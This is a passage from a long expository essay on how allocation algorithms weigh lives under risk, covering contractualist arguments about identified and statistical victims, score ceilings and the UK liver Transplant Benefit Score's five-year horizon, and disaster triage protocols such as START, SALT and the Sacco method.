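Ex ante contractualism also gives identified people priority when a rescue competes with prevention. In another of Frick's examples, a miner, Jones, will die without a costly rescue. The same money could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred future miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would save Jones, since no future miner has as strong a complaint as someone facing certain death. Rüger replies that the ex post view need not disagree, because the chance that two or more of the future miners would die is only about 60%. With a thousand future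 miners, the money would save twenty lives on average. Frick agrees that the ex ante view goes too far in that case, and he would count the larger loss of life as a separate reason. Rüger objects that a defender of the ex post view could appeal to the same reason whenever that view gave an unwelcome answer.

### Checking each stage

Judging policies only by people's prospects would justify some terrible ones. Scanlon's example is a rule under which doctors pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. Everyone might have better prospects under this rule, since each person would probably gain from the medical advances and escape the experiments.

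Frick answers with a "decomposition test", which Suikkanen sets out. We break the policy into the separate actions it requires and ask whether each is justifiable to everyone at the time someone has to carry it out. The experiments fail the test because nobody can justify them to the person on the operating table.

Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But she thinks the town may not forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if five patients would die as a result, because by then the risk is no longer in that pedestrian's interest. Fried asks why the pedestrian's interests at that later moment should be the ones that count. Jane is the same person when she agrees to a rule in advance as when she learns that it will harm her and wants to back out.

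Applying the test can mean that more people die. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells a wartime story that its source, Anatol Rapoport, could not vouch for. Bomber pilots at a Pacific base had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. The plan would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival before the draw and saved twenty-five more pilots in every hundred, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks this was right, because after the draw the commanders would have been sending particular pilots to certain death.

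The lifeboat policy also has stages. When the boat launches, the captain knows that somebody is alone in the north, and the argument from equal prospects no longer applies. The person in the north has no stronger complaint than any of the five, so the larger-group rule doesn't fail as plainly as the experiments do. But the captain again faces one claim against five equal ones, and anyone who rejects the tiebreaker argument can again ask for a coin toss. The ex ante argument settles the matter only if the designer may hold people to the policy after the tide has come in. Makers of driverless cars face the same question, since they too set a policy before they know whom a collision will involve.

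### When the verdict depends on what we know

The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau describes a field that contains an unexploded mine. If nobody removes it, one of a hundred labourers will suffer a serious injury. Only one person can remove it, and doing so will give that person pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. On the ex ante view, each labourer's 1 in 100 chance of injury gives them a complaint only a tenth as strong as the remover's, so the mine may stay in the ground. If we knew which labourer would step on it, that labourer's complaint would be ten times as strong as the remover's, and the remover would have to clear the mine.

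Fried's explanation is that contractualists ask people to agree at the moment of the emergency and then let them argue from whatever they happen to know. She doubts that certain harms and risks of harm differ in kind. Suppose a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it. We can describe the same vaccination programme as a tiny risk to each person or as about ten expected deaths.

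Rüger makes the point with a variant of Vaccine 3. We test all the children and find that the vaccine will fail for exactly a thousand of them, but we lose the records before anyone learns which ones. Each child's prospects are now the same as under Vaccine 2, so the ex ante view permits a vaccine that it would have forbidden if the records had survived. Frick discusses a similar case in which a test could identify the children but would cost too much. He thinks we could justify giving the vaccine by telling each child that it was very likely to help them and that there are fair limits to what we can spend on finding out more.

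In a harsher example of Rüger's, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either kill the one in the last box or disfigure the other twenty-five, which would lower the score of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, you should save her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain fires at the last box and 9.52 if he fires at the rest. On the ex ante view, you should then let the person in the last box die. With these scores, that holds whenever there are more than twenty other hostages, the same threshold you would get by adding up the losses.

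Those who say that the victim's identity is irrelevant give the child who dies under Vaccine 2 a stronger complaint because, had that child lived, another would have died. Frick replies that this combines the complaints of different people across different possible outcomes, and so brings aggregation back in.

Otsuka's answer, as Steuwer reports it, begins with a government that can avert a catastrophe by releasing a hazard over either Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or California, where exactly one of forty million people will die. In the first version, the person who would die already has a rare genetic predisposition, but no one knows who it is. Other versions, the last of them Steuwer's own, change how the death comes about.

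| Version | What threatens the Californians | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Dust that kills the one person with the predisposition | Certain | 1 |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel that picks one person at random | Certain | 1 |
| Guns | A gun aimed at each person, with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | A gas with a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

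As far as anyone can tell, each Californian's risk is 1 in 40 million in every version, so on Frick's view Bob should always keep his leg. Otsuka would protect the Californians in both Dust and Wheel. Steuwer treats the two cases differently. In Dust, somebody is already doomed, and that person has a full complaint against dying even though we can't name them. In Wheel, the victim is luckless, because before the spin it isn't true of anyone that they will die.

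Steuwer argues that the ex post view has its own problems. In Gas, everyone's complaint is tiny however we describe the people affected, so defenders of the view must either accept the gas or add up tiny complaints. The view can also make the verdict depend on who makes the decision. Suppose a chemical would save every Californian's little finger at a 1 in 40 million risk of death to each. The chance that it kills anyone in Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, is only slightly over 1%, so the county might be allowed to use it. If the state made the same decision for everyone, a death would be likely and the chemical might be forbidden. Similarly, a hospital network could get a different answer if it checked a triage rule one hospital at a time than if it checked the rule for all its hospitals together.

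Steuwer's view has drawbacks too. If the wheel picked ten people instead of one, the view would still permit ten deaths to save Bob's leg. Steuwer accepts this but suggests that a large enough loss of life could override Bob's complaint, as many philosophers believe about other rules that protect individuals. The view also requires some events to be matters of real chance. Steuwer argues that even if physics fixes everything in advance, a coin toss can still be open at the level at which people make choices.

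Suikkanen tries to combine the two perspectives by letting people complain both about what happened to them and about the risk they faced. This favours Vaccine 2 if the complaint about risk is given enough weight, but the account does not specify how much.

Repeated decisions cause a difficulty for limited aggregation. Suppose a program chooses a million times, each time for a different patient, between curing a headache and removing a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each patient might sensibly prefer the cure. If the program always chooses the cure, it cures a million headaches and lets one person die on average. Limited aggregation forbids making that exchange in a single step. Joe Horton has argued that limited aggregation has unacceptable implications in cases with risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without risk,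 and attributes it to certain principles about how choices at different times must fit together, which Wu rejects.

### What better prediction does to the argument

Automated systems make these puzzles practical because they predict what will happen to particular people. Suppose Alan often digs for bait on the northern sandbank, and the coastguard's software uses this to forecast the chance that he will be the one stranded there. If he isn't, each of the other five is equally likely to be. If the boat always goes to the larger group, their chances are as follows.

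| Forecast chance that Alan is in the north | Alan's chance of living | Each other person's chance of living |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Certain | 0 | 1 |

Five people survive in every row, but Alan's complaint changes, and its strength depends on how we measure it. If we compare how much each person stands to lose, a forecast of 0.9 means that sending the boat south lowers Alan's chance of survival by 0.40 relative to a coin toss, while a coin toss would lower each of the others' chances by 0.48. The boat still goes south, and the losses are equal only when the forecast reaches certainty. If we look instead at the person with the worst prospects, a coin toss is better once the forecast passes 0.5, though it saves two fewer people on average. A designer who relies on the ex ante argument has to say which measure the program uses.

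The effect is larger in the vaccine case. Suppose screening puts one child's risk under Vaccine 2 at *r*, while the other children's risk stays at about 1 in 1,000. On Rüger's scores, that child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is 8 − 10(1 − *r*), and any other child's complaint against Vaccine 1 is about 1.99. The first complaint is stronger once *r* passes roughly 0.4. So if the highest risk among a million children rises from 0.39 to 0.41 and nothing else changes, the ex ante view switches from Vaccine 2, with about a thousand expected deaths, to Vaccine 1, which leaves a million children with a paralysed leg.

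Prediction can also strengthen the case for saving the greater number. If a model could identify the two future miners who would die without the safety work, each would have a claim as strong as Jones's. Frick's reason for putting Jones first would no longer apply, leaving two claims against one of equal strength.

One response is to keep such predictions out of the system, so that everyone's prospects stay equal and the policy still passes. This is a bad idea whenever the prediction makes a new option possible. If we could produce both vaccines after all, we could use the prediction to give Vaccine 1 to the thousand children whom Vaccine 2 would not protect, and nobody would die. Without the prediction, about a thousand children would die.

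Chosen ignorance is a weak justification even where it opens no new option. Frick's reply about the cost of testing does not help a hospital whose software has already calculated the scores. Steuwer describes a doctor who has to give two unconscious patients with different diseases the same treatment, which will help one and harm the other. Because the doctor doesn't know who has which disease, the treatment can look like a good gamble for each patient. But the doctor knows that their interests conflict, and should not pretend otherwise.

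There is a better case for keeping to a fair choice after learning whom it will harm. Rüger imagines two vaccines, each of which would fail a different thousand children, whom no one can yet identify. We pick one, and then learn which children it will fail. Switching to the other would only move the deaths to other children, and Rüger calls this an unnecessary second lottery. A relief agency could likewise keep to its policy after a forecast shows who will be harmed, if every alternative would harm as many people just as badly.

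The changing verdicts therefore look more like an objection to Frick's version of the theory than a reason to withhold predictions. On Steuwer's version, deleting a forecast doesn't change the verdict, because a doomed person is doomed whether or not the system can name them. That avoids the odd result about lost records, but it is hard to program. A risk score of 1 in 1,000 could describe either a group in which everyone runs that risk by chance or a group in which one person in a thousand was always going to die. Counting deaths afterwards wouldn't show which, so someone would have to know how the harm comes about.

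A designer can still ask the people a system will serve which policy gives them the best prospects. But if their answer is the only justification for the policy, that justification may fail once the system learns more about who will be affected. One way to test this is to run the same decision twice, first with individual forecasts hidden and then with them visible, keeping the options and the expected number of deaths the same, and see whether the recommended policy changes.

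## Setting a ceiling on what counts

A program that adds up lives can still leave some out if its score has a ceiling, above which more people or more years of life add nothing. Below the ceiling, it behaves like a program without one, so a designer who tests it with one person against five will see nothing wrong.

### How a ceiling enters a score

The simplest ceiling is a hard limit. If a program scores a rescue as the number of people saved or 100, whichever is smaller, then saving 40 people scores 40, while saving 100 people and saving a million both score 100. A system can have such a limit unintentionally, for example because the highest option on an incident form is "100 or more".

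A curve that flattens has a similar effect without a visible cut-off. If the score is the square root of the number saved, the first person adds 1 and the hundredth adds about 0.05. Other curves approach a maximum, for example 100 × (1 − e^(−n/100)), where *n* is the number saved. This score never reaches 100, but it is 99.995 for a thousand people.

A time horizon caps the years of life counted for each person, not the number of people counted. With a five-year horizon, a program gives the same credit to someone who would live five more years as to someone who would live fifty.

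The table applies the hard limit and both curves to two problems.

| Score | 100 saved for certain | Even chance of saving 1,000 | 1,000 saved in one disaster | 1,000 saved in ten districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hard limit of 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Curve levelling off at 100 | 63 | 50 | 100 | 632 |
| Square root | 10 | 15.8 | 31.6 | 100 |

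In the first problem, a rescue service must choose between saving 100 people for certain and taking an even chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves 500 on average. Under the hard limit, success scores 100 and failure scores 0, so the gamble is worth 50 and the program takes the certain 100. It would also turn down a 99% chance of saving a million people, which scores 99. If the program averaged first and applied the limit afterwards, the gamble would score 100, the same as the certain option, but it could never score higher.

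Some people would save 100 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 1,000, because they dread a decision that might save nobody. That is reasonable for a single choice but harder to defend as a policy. Ten certain rescues save 1,000 people. Ten independent gambles save 5,000 on average, and they save fewer than 1,000 only if all ten fail, which happens about one time in a thousand. The people at risk may also prefer the gamble. If the same 1,000 people are in danger either way, and nobody knows which 100 would be saved for certain, the gamble gives each of them a 50% chance of living instead of 10%.

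The second problem is that a disaster's score depends on how the program groups its cases. A thousand people in one disaster score 100 under the hard limit, but if the database lists them under ten districts of a hundred people each, they score 1,000. Suppose one relief team can go either to a town of 1,000 people or to a pair of villages with 100 people each. If the database has one entry for the town and one for each village, the town scores 100 and the villages score 200 together, so the team goes to the villages and helps 800 fewer people. If the town is entered by district, it gets the team. A local official could therefore raise a town's priority by filing ten district reports instead of one. Timing can also change the score. A program that applies its limit once a day can give casualties who arrive on either side of midnight a higher score than the same number arriving together.

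With the square root curve, the system takes the gamble, but splitting the thousand people into smaller groups still triples their total score. Any curve that flattens has this problem. For the total to stay the same however people are grouped, a group of *n* must score as much as *n* groups of one, so the score must be proportional to the number of people. A designer who wants a ceiling must therefore also define what counts as one case, and should do so before anyone files a report.

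### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

The best-documented ceiling in a working allocation system is on years of life. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Until then, livers went first to a local transplant centre, which usually chose its sickest suitable patient. The new scheme ranks patients across the country by how much each would gain from the liver on offer. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, it aims to gain more years of life from transplanted livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

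NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the rules in force from October 2025. Livers from adults who died by brain-stem criteria go first to super-urgent patients and a few other groups. A random draw then sends 10% of the remaining livers to patients with unusual complications, in order of waiting time. The other 90% go by the Transplant Benefit Score, which a computer calculates from 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, including both their ages. The score is one statistical model's estimate of how long the patient would survive with this liver, minus a second model's estimate of how long the patient would survive without a transplant.

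NHS Blood and Transplant explains in a paper on updating the score that both estimates stop at five years. The score is, in effect, the number of days a patient is expected to live in the next five years with the liver, minus the number expected without it. Nobody can score more than 1,826, the number of days in five years.

Two hypothetical patients illustrate the effect of a ceiling. The younger would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 35 years with one. The older would live 9 months without a transplant and 13 years with one. For simplicity, the example assumes these figures are certain.

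| Horizon | Younger patient's gain in years | Older patient's gain in years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| 10 years | 7.5 | 9.25 |
| 20 years | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| None | 32.5 | 12.25 |

The younger patient gains more than twice as much when there is no horizon, but the five-year score ranks the older patient first. A ten-year horizon doesn't change the order. As long as both patients would outlive the horizon with a new liver, extending it adds the same amount to both scores, so the patient who would die sooner without a transplant stays ahead. In this example, the horizon has to reach almost fifteen years before the younger patient ranks first.

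A patient group raised this problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began, in official comments quoted in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues. The group wrote that the five-year cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that the model ignored how many more years a younger person loses by dying, and what a long wait does to a career or a family. The developers said they chose five years because they had data for that period and not for longer.

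### What happened to younger patients

Researchers later measured the effect by modelling the scores of 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. They combined the patients' records with synthetic data and compared people aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. Median disease severity was the same in both groups.

| Median estimate | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
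|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all the difference between the two groups comes from the second row. Most people survive five years after a transplant, so the ceiling leaves little variation in the first row, and the estimate of survival without a transplant determines the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm mostly measures need, although its developers promoted it as also accounting for survival after the operation.

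The Edinburgh researchers also found that an older patient could score high enough to expect a liver before being sick enough to meet the usual minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough, however ill they were. The modelling supports only the weaker claim that younger patients have to be much sicker. The researchers warned that the predictions may be inaccurate because follow-up was limited and the waiting-list data may be biased.

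The scheme should not necessarily have ranked patients by the last row of the invented example, because a patient who misses one liver may get the next. If the next suitable liver arrives more than nine months but less than two and a half years later, giving the first to the older patient saves both, while giving it to the younger patient lets the older one die. Waits are often short enough for this to work. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 59% and 74% of adults who joined the non-urgent list got a transplant within a year, depending on the year they joined. But the score does not account for whether a younger patient can safely wait, or for other harm that waiting does. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, described being too ill by the second year to do anything but nap on the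 sofa.

### Defence and revision

The scheme's defenders point to its effect on deaths. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that fewer people died on the waiting list in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Livers moved from younger to older patients, and death rates on the list evened out across ages. Anyone who thinks a 65-year-old's next five years matter as much as a 30-year-old's might consider that a success.

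The longer record is less clear. In the ninety-month review, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Covid disrupted some of those years. The scheme also replaced regional offers with national ones when it changed the score, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any lives saved were due to national offers or a better estimate of need.

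Officials have revised the score but have so far kept its horizon. Separately, the first version wrongly predicted that, other things being equal, patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than patients without cancer, and for about three years cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer.

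A formal review followed. In April 2025, seven patient organisations sent a joint response, published by PSC Support as *NLOS Review* (2025), asking the reviewers to give more weight to years of life beyond the five-year cap, since longer-term data now existed. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. According to PSC Support's September 2025 statement, *NLOS*, the draft report instead recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed an appeals process and a calculator for priority scores.

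A need-based score would not count years gained, so there would be no ceiling to lift. It could still help younger patients if it stopped treating their age as a sign that they can wait. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and moving into implementation by the end of 2025. The old score appears to have stayed in use meanwhile, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes it as the basis for offers.

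### Why a designer might still want one

Predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. Half of a group of kidney recipients may still be alive after fifteen years, so a model of lifetime survival has to rely on data from people who had their operations long ago, under older treatment. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives this kind of uncertainty as one reason most countries have ranked liver patients by urgency and made little use of expected outcomes.

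This is a good reason to trust distant years less, but a five-year horizon counts the fifth year in full and the sixth not at all. A designer could instead extrapolate beyond the data and give each later year a smaller weight. If the weight falls by 10% a year, the younger of the invented patients leads 7.1 to 6.4. If it falls by 15%, the older one leads 4.7 to 4.1. Choosing the rate still involves a judgment about age, but the designer has to make it openly.

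Ceilings on numbers of people have a similar defence, because a few extreme estimates can dominate a total. Suppose an agency divides supplies in proportion to reported need. Nine villages correctly report 80 people each, and a tenth, with 50 people, reports 50,000 because of a typing error. Without a limit, the tenth village gets 99% of the supplies. With a limit of 100, it gets 12%, much closer to its fair share of 6%. But a city that really had 50,000 people in need would also get 12%. It would be better to keep the full number and have someone check whether any report above the limit is a typing error or a real catastrophe. Some designers want a limit for a moral reason, to stop very large numbers from justifying extreme acts, and checking the data does not address that concern.

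### Finding a ceiling in the records

The most direct test is to multiply the stakes and see whether the priority score changes. A tester can raise the number of people at stake from 100 to 1,000 and then to 10,000, or extend a patient's expected life after treatment from ten years to forty, with everything else fixed. If the score stops changing, there is a ceiling between the last two values that gave different scores. If the score changes by smaller and smaller amounts, the system uses a flattening curve instead. Splitting one incident into ten and merging it again will reveal either a ceiling or a flattening curve.

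In past records, a hard limit leaves many cases tied at the highest score, and a tie-break such as order of arrival decides between them. A time horizon is harder to spot. The UK scheme calculates scores to five decimal places, so ties are rare and the ranking looks precise. The horizon shows up in one component of the score, the estimate of survival after transplant, which hardly varies between patients who could expect very different lifespans.

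Routine monitoring can miss this if it also covers only a limited period. The ninety-month review follows patients for up to two years after they join the list and one year after a transplant, so it could not show years of life lost after that. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose story Narayanan and colleagues retell from the *Financial Times*, discovered the age effect with a public web calculator that a surgeon's team had built. Health service staff had repeatedly told Meredith that the score was too hard to understand, but changing one entry in the calculator shows how the score treats age.

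## Sorting casualties by protocol

The UK's liver score estimates how much each patient stands to gain, but ambulance crews at a bombing or a train crash have no time for that. They sort the injured with a flow chart, spend less than a minute on each person, and attach a coloured tag showing who should go to hospital first. The stated aim is to do the most good for the greatest number, but no step in the best-known chart depends on how many casualties there are.

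### START and its four colours

That chart, Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START), dates from the 1980s and has four checks. Responders use it widely in the United States, Canada, Australia and elsewhere, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022).

1. **Walking.** The responder tells everyone who can walk to go to a separate area. They get a green tag, for minor injuries.
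2. **Breathing.** If someone isn't breathing, the responder opens the airway. A person who still doesn't breathe gets a black tag, for dead or beyond help. A person who starts breathing again gets a red tag, for immediate, and so does anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute.
3. **Circulation.** Anyone with no pulse at the wrist gets a red tag. Some versions use a pressed fingertip instead, and look for colour to return within two seconds.
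4. **Mental status.** Anyone who can't follow a simple command gets a red tag. Everyone left gets yellow, for delayed.

Crews take the red patients to hospital first, and then the yellow ones.

Every check concerns one person's body, so someone breathing 35 times a minute gets a red tag whether there are ten casualties or a thousand, and whether two ambulances are coming or fifty. *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), in which an American expert committee proposed a national guideline, points out that answering a call for 30 victims with 4 ambulances is different from answering it with 16. It also notes that most such protocols don't distinguish between patients with the same colour tag, although some of them will need treatment sooner than others.

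The missing order can matter a great deal to waiting patients. The HMP Global Learning Network trade article *Trauma Scoring System Takes Subjective Out of Triage* describes an exercise in which one group of responders sent patients 22 and 30 away first, while the other groups sent them last or next to last.

### SALT and the grey tag

The committee's guideline, SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, and treatment or transport), combines parts of the nine protocols the committee reviewed.

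The responder starts by calling out to everyone, and people who can walk go to a set place. The responder goes first to those who lie still or are visibly losing a lot of blood, then to those who can't walk but can wave. The people who walked are checked later, because some of them may have serious injuries. Before choosing a tag, the responder does whatever can save a life quickly, such as stopping major bleeding, opening an airway, relieving trapped air in the chest or injecting an antidote.

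Anyone who still isn't breathing gets a black tag. For the rest, the responder checks whether the person obeys commands, has a pulse, breathes without distress and has no uncontrolled bleeding. Someone who passes all four gets green if the injuries are minor and yellow otherwise. For someone who fails any of them, the flow chart in the University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage Handout* has one more question: "Likely to survive given current resources?" If the answer is yes, the tag is red. If not, it is grey, for "expectant", and crews help that person only when they have capacity to spare.

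Here the number of casualties can affect a patient's tag. The committee intended the grey category to grow or shrink with the size of the incident and the help available, and told responders to recheck grey patients as more help arrives. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, had already argued that nobody can define an expectant injury without knowing the number of casualties and the available resources. But the grey tag only removes some patients from the red group. It doesn't rank those who remain, a problem the committee left for later work.

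It is also unclear whether responders use the grey tag as the committee intended. In *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims* (2020), three trained raters sorted the records of 247 injured children three times, as if each child were one of 10, 100 or 1,000 victims. The share they tagged grey did not rise with the number of victims, but they tagged more children as minor, with a 27.8% increase from 10 to 100 victims and another 7.0% from 100 to 1,000. They also agreed with each other less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of raters scored 0.37 to 0.59 with 10 victims and 0.05 to 0.36 with 1,000. The sample may have included few children close to death, which would leave little room for more grey tags. Still, the raters seem to have been more willing to downgrade mildly injured children than to tag badly injured ones grey.

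One remedy is to list the injuries that count as expectant. In *Development and validation of SALT Triage method* (Mehralian, Pazokian and colleagues, 2023), two nurses sorted 100 simulated patients, first with ordinary SALT and later with a version that listed examples such as full-thickness burns over 80% of the body. With the ordinary version, the nurses chose the right tag for 62 and 55 patients, and the first nurse tagged two people grey (expectant) who should have been red (immediate). With the list, both got 92 right, including all eight grey patients. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since the nurses had sorted the same patients before. A drawback is that the list counts a burn over 80% of the body as expectant whether there are ten casualties or a thousand, so the definition no longer depends on resources.

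### Finding the order that saves the most people

The Sacco Triage Method, named after the mathematician Bill Sacco, replaces the colours with a calculation. *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009) describes how it works. The responder gives each casualty 0 to 4 points each for breathing rate, pulse and the best movement the person can make, for a total of 0 to 12. The method takes the chance of survival at each score from the records of trauma centres in Pennsylvania. A panel of 11 trauma specialists estimated how the score of someone left at the scene would fall every half hour.

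Let *v*(*s*, *t*) be the number of people with score *s* who leave in period *t*, and *P*(*s*, *t*) the chance that each of them survives. A computer then chooses the numbers that make the following sum, over all scores and periods, as large as possible:

Σ *P*(*s*, *t*) × *v*(*s*, *t*)

The evacuation order cannot use more transport places in any period than are available, or include more people with a given score than there are at the scene. Because these limits depend on the number of casualties and the number of places, the best order can change when either number does. Standard software finds the best order in seconds.

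In a small example of the calculation, six people need to go to hospital, with three places available now and three more in an hour.

| Casualties | Survival if moved now | Survival if moved in an hour | Gain from going now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worst hurt | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Two in between | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two least hurt | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

| Order | Who goes now | Expected survivors |
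|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three | 3.48 |
| Worst hurt first | Both worst hurt and one in between | 3.66 |
| Largest gain first | Both in between and one worst hurt | 3.86 |

The Sacco calculation would pick the last order. The result under START depends on the tags. If the two worst hurt and the two in between are all red, the crew can take any three of them, and an average of 3.66 or 3.86 people survive, depending on which one it leaves. If only the two worst hurt are red and the other four are yellow, the third place might go to one of the least hurt. An average of 3.28 people would then survive, fewer than if the crew had drawn lots. With six places at the start, 4.10 people would survive on average and the order wouldn't matter.

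Each casualty in this example takes one place, so each choice is between two people. When a worst-hurt person waits, the place goes to someone who gains twice as much from it. A designer who refuses to add up claims could therefore accept the largest-gain order, provided that the strength of a claim depends only on what the person stands to gain. On Voorhoeve's definition, being worse off also makes a claim stronger, which is a reason to take the worst hurt first. In this case, that would save 0.20 fewer lives on average than the largest-gain order.

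The figures in Navin and colleagues' article show the same pattern for gunshot wounds. The table combines their survival estimates with the panel's forecasts. (The program itself uses a smoothed version of the forecasts.)

| Score | Tag under START | Survival if moved at once | Survival if moved after 30 minutes | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Red | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
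| 7 | Yellow | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

A crew that takes red patients first gives its earliest places to people whose chances of survival are poor whether they go early or late. People who score 7 lose more than half of their chance of survival while they wait.

The best order also depends on the travel time to hospital. If the journey takes 90 minutes, Navin and colleagues put people with scores of 7, 6 and 5 first. If it takes 120 minutes, they put people with scores of 8 to 12 first, presumably because few of the others would survive the trip.

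### Simulations, drills and patient records

Navin and colleagues compared the two methods in 18 simulations with 60 casualties each. The table shows three of them, in which ten people had each of the scores 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 and the number of transport places varied. If everyone could have left at once, 18.6 people would have survived on average. (The article labels these runs inconsistently, but the totals fit only this reading.)

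| Places per half hour | Expected survivors, Sacco | Expected survivors, START |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.0 | 10.5 to 12.2 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 5.2 to 7.9 |
| 6 | 11.2 | 0.8 to 4.3 |

The figures for START are ranges because the protocol doesn't specify which red patient goes first. Across all 18 simulations, the Sacco method saved between 3 and 12 more people out of 60.

The simulations could not have shown START saving more lives than the Sacco method, because they judged both by the same survival and deterioration figures that the Sacco method uses to find the order that saves the most people. They show how many lives START would lose if those figures were right. *Mass Casualty Triage* criticises earlier simulations by the method's creators on related grounds, because the same group of experts helped to develop the rule and then to validate it.

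Drills test whether responders can apply a protocol correctly. Wisnesky and colleagues include an exercise by Navin's team with 20 actors and 79 mannequins. Responders sorted 91.7% of casualties correctly with the Sacco method and 71.0% with START. The developers again ran the test, and sorting a casualty correctly doesn't show that the patient would have lived.

The largest comparison from outside the company applied several methods to the records of 530,695 trauma patients, none of them from a mass-casualty incident. It measured how often a method rated a patient who died as worse off than one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025) gives the results as 0.85 for START and 0.883 for Sacco, but only 0.82 for an unadjusted version of the Sacco score. Suda and colleagues, who were updating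 the German guideline for severe injuries, concluded that no single protocol is demonstrably superior in all respects.

Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage*, compared SALT with META, a Spanish protocol that also picks out patients who need an early surgical assessment. They applied both to 3,097 adult patients from a trauma centre in Milwaukee and checked the red tags against two standards, one based on vital signs and the other on criteria that experts agreed on.

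| Standard | Protocol | Urgent patients correctly tagged red | Other patients correctly not tagged red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | META | 91.5% | 60.8% |
| Vital signs | SALT | 94.9% | 72.7% |
| Expert criteria | META | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Expert criteria | SALT | 68.6% | 71.8% |

SALT identifies more of the urgent patients by one standard, and META identifies more by the other. The tags predict death in both protocols. Under SALT, 14.3% of patients tagged red died, compared with 1.1% of those tagged yellow. Under META, the figures were 10.5% and 1.6%. A study like this can't show which protocol would save more people in a disaster, because that also depends on which patients are taken from the scene first.

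### Marking too many people urgent

In the same study, about 15% of the patients needed immediate care by the expert criteria, but META tagged about 45% of them red and SALT about 34%. Over-triage, the share of people marked for immediate care who are not critically injured, was about 74% under META and 70% under SALT. *Mass Casualty Triage* reports that after a train crash in 2002, responders using START put 65 of 132 patients in too urgent a category and only 3 in one that was not urgent enough.

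In ordinary emergencies, hospitals accept a good deal of over-triage to avoid missing anyone. Frykberg argues that this becomes dangerous when casualties outnumber the staff, because the critically injured get lost among the others. In Frykberg's figures from ten bombings, or groups of bombings, between 1969 and 1995, over-triage ranged from 8% to 80%, and between 0% and 37% of the critically injured survivors later died. Over-triage and the death rate rose together, with a correlation of 0.92. After the pub bombings in Guildford, England, in 1974, responders sent 24 people for immediate care. Of these, 22 were critically injured, and none of them died. After the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, responders sent 96 people for immediate care. Only 19 were critically injured, and 7 of them died.

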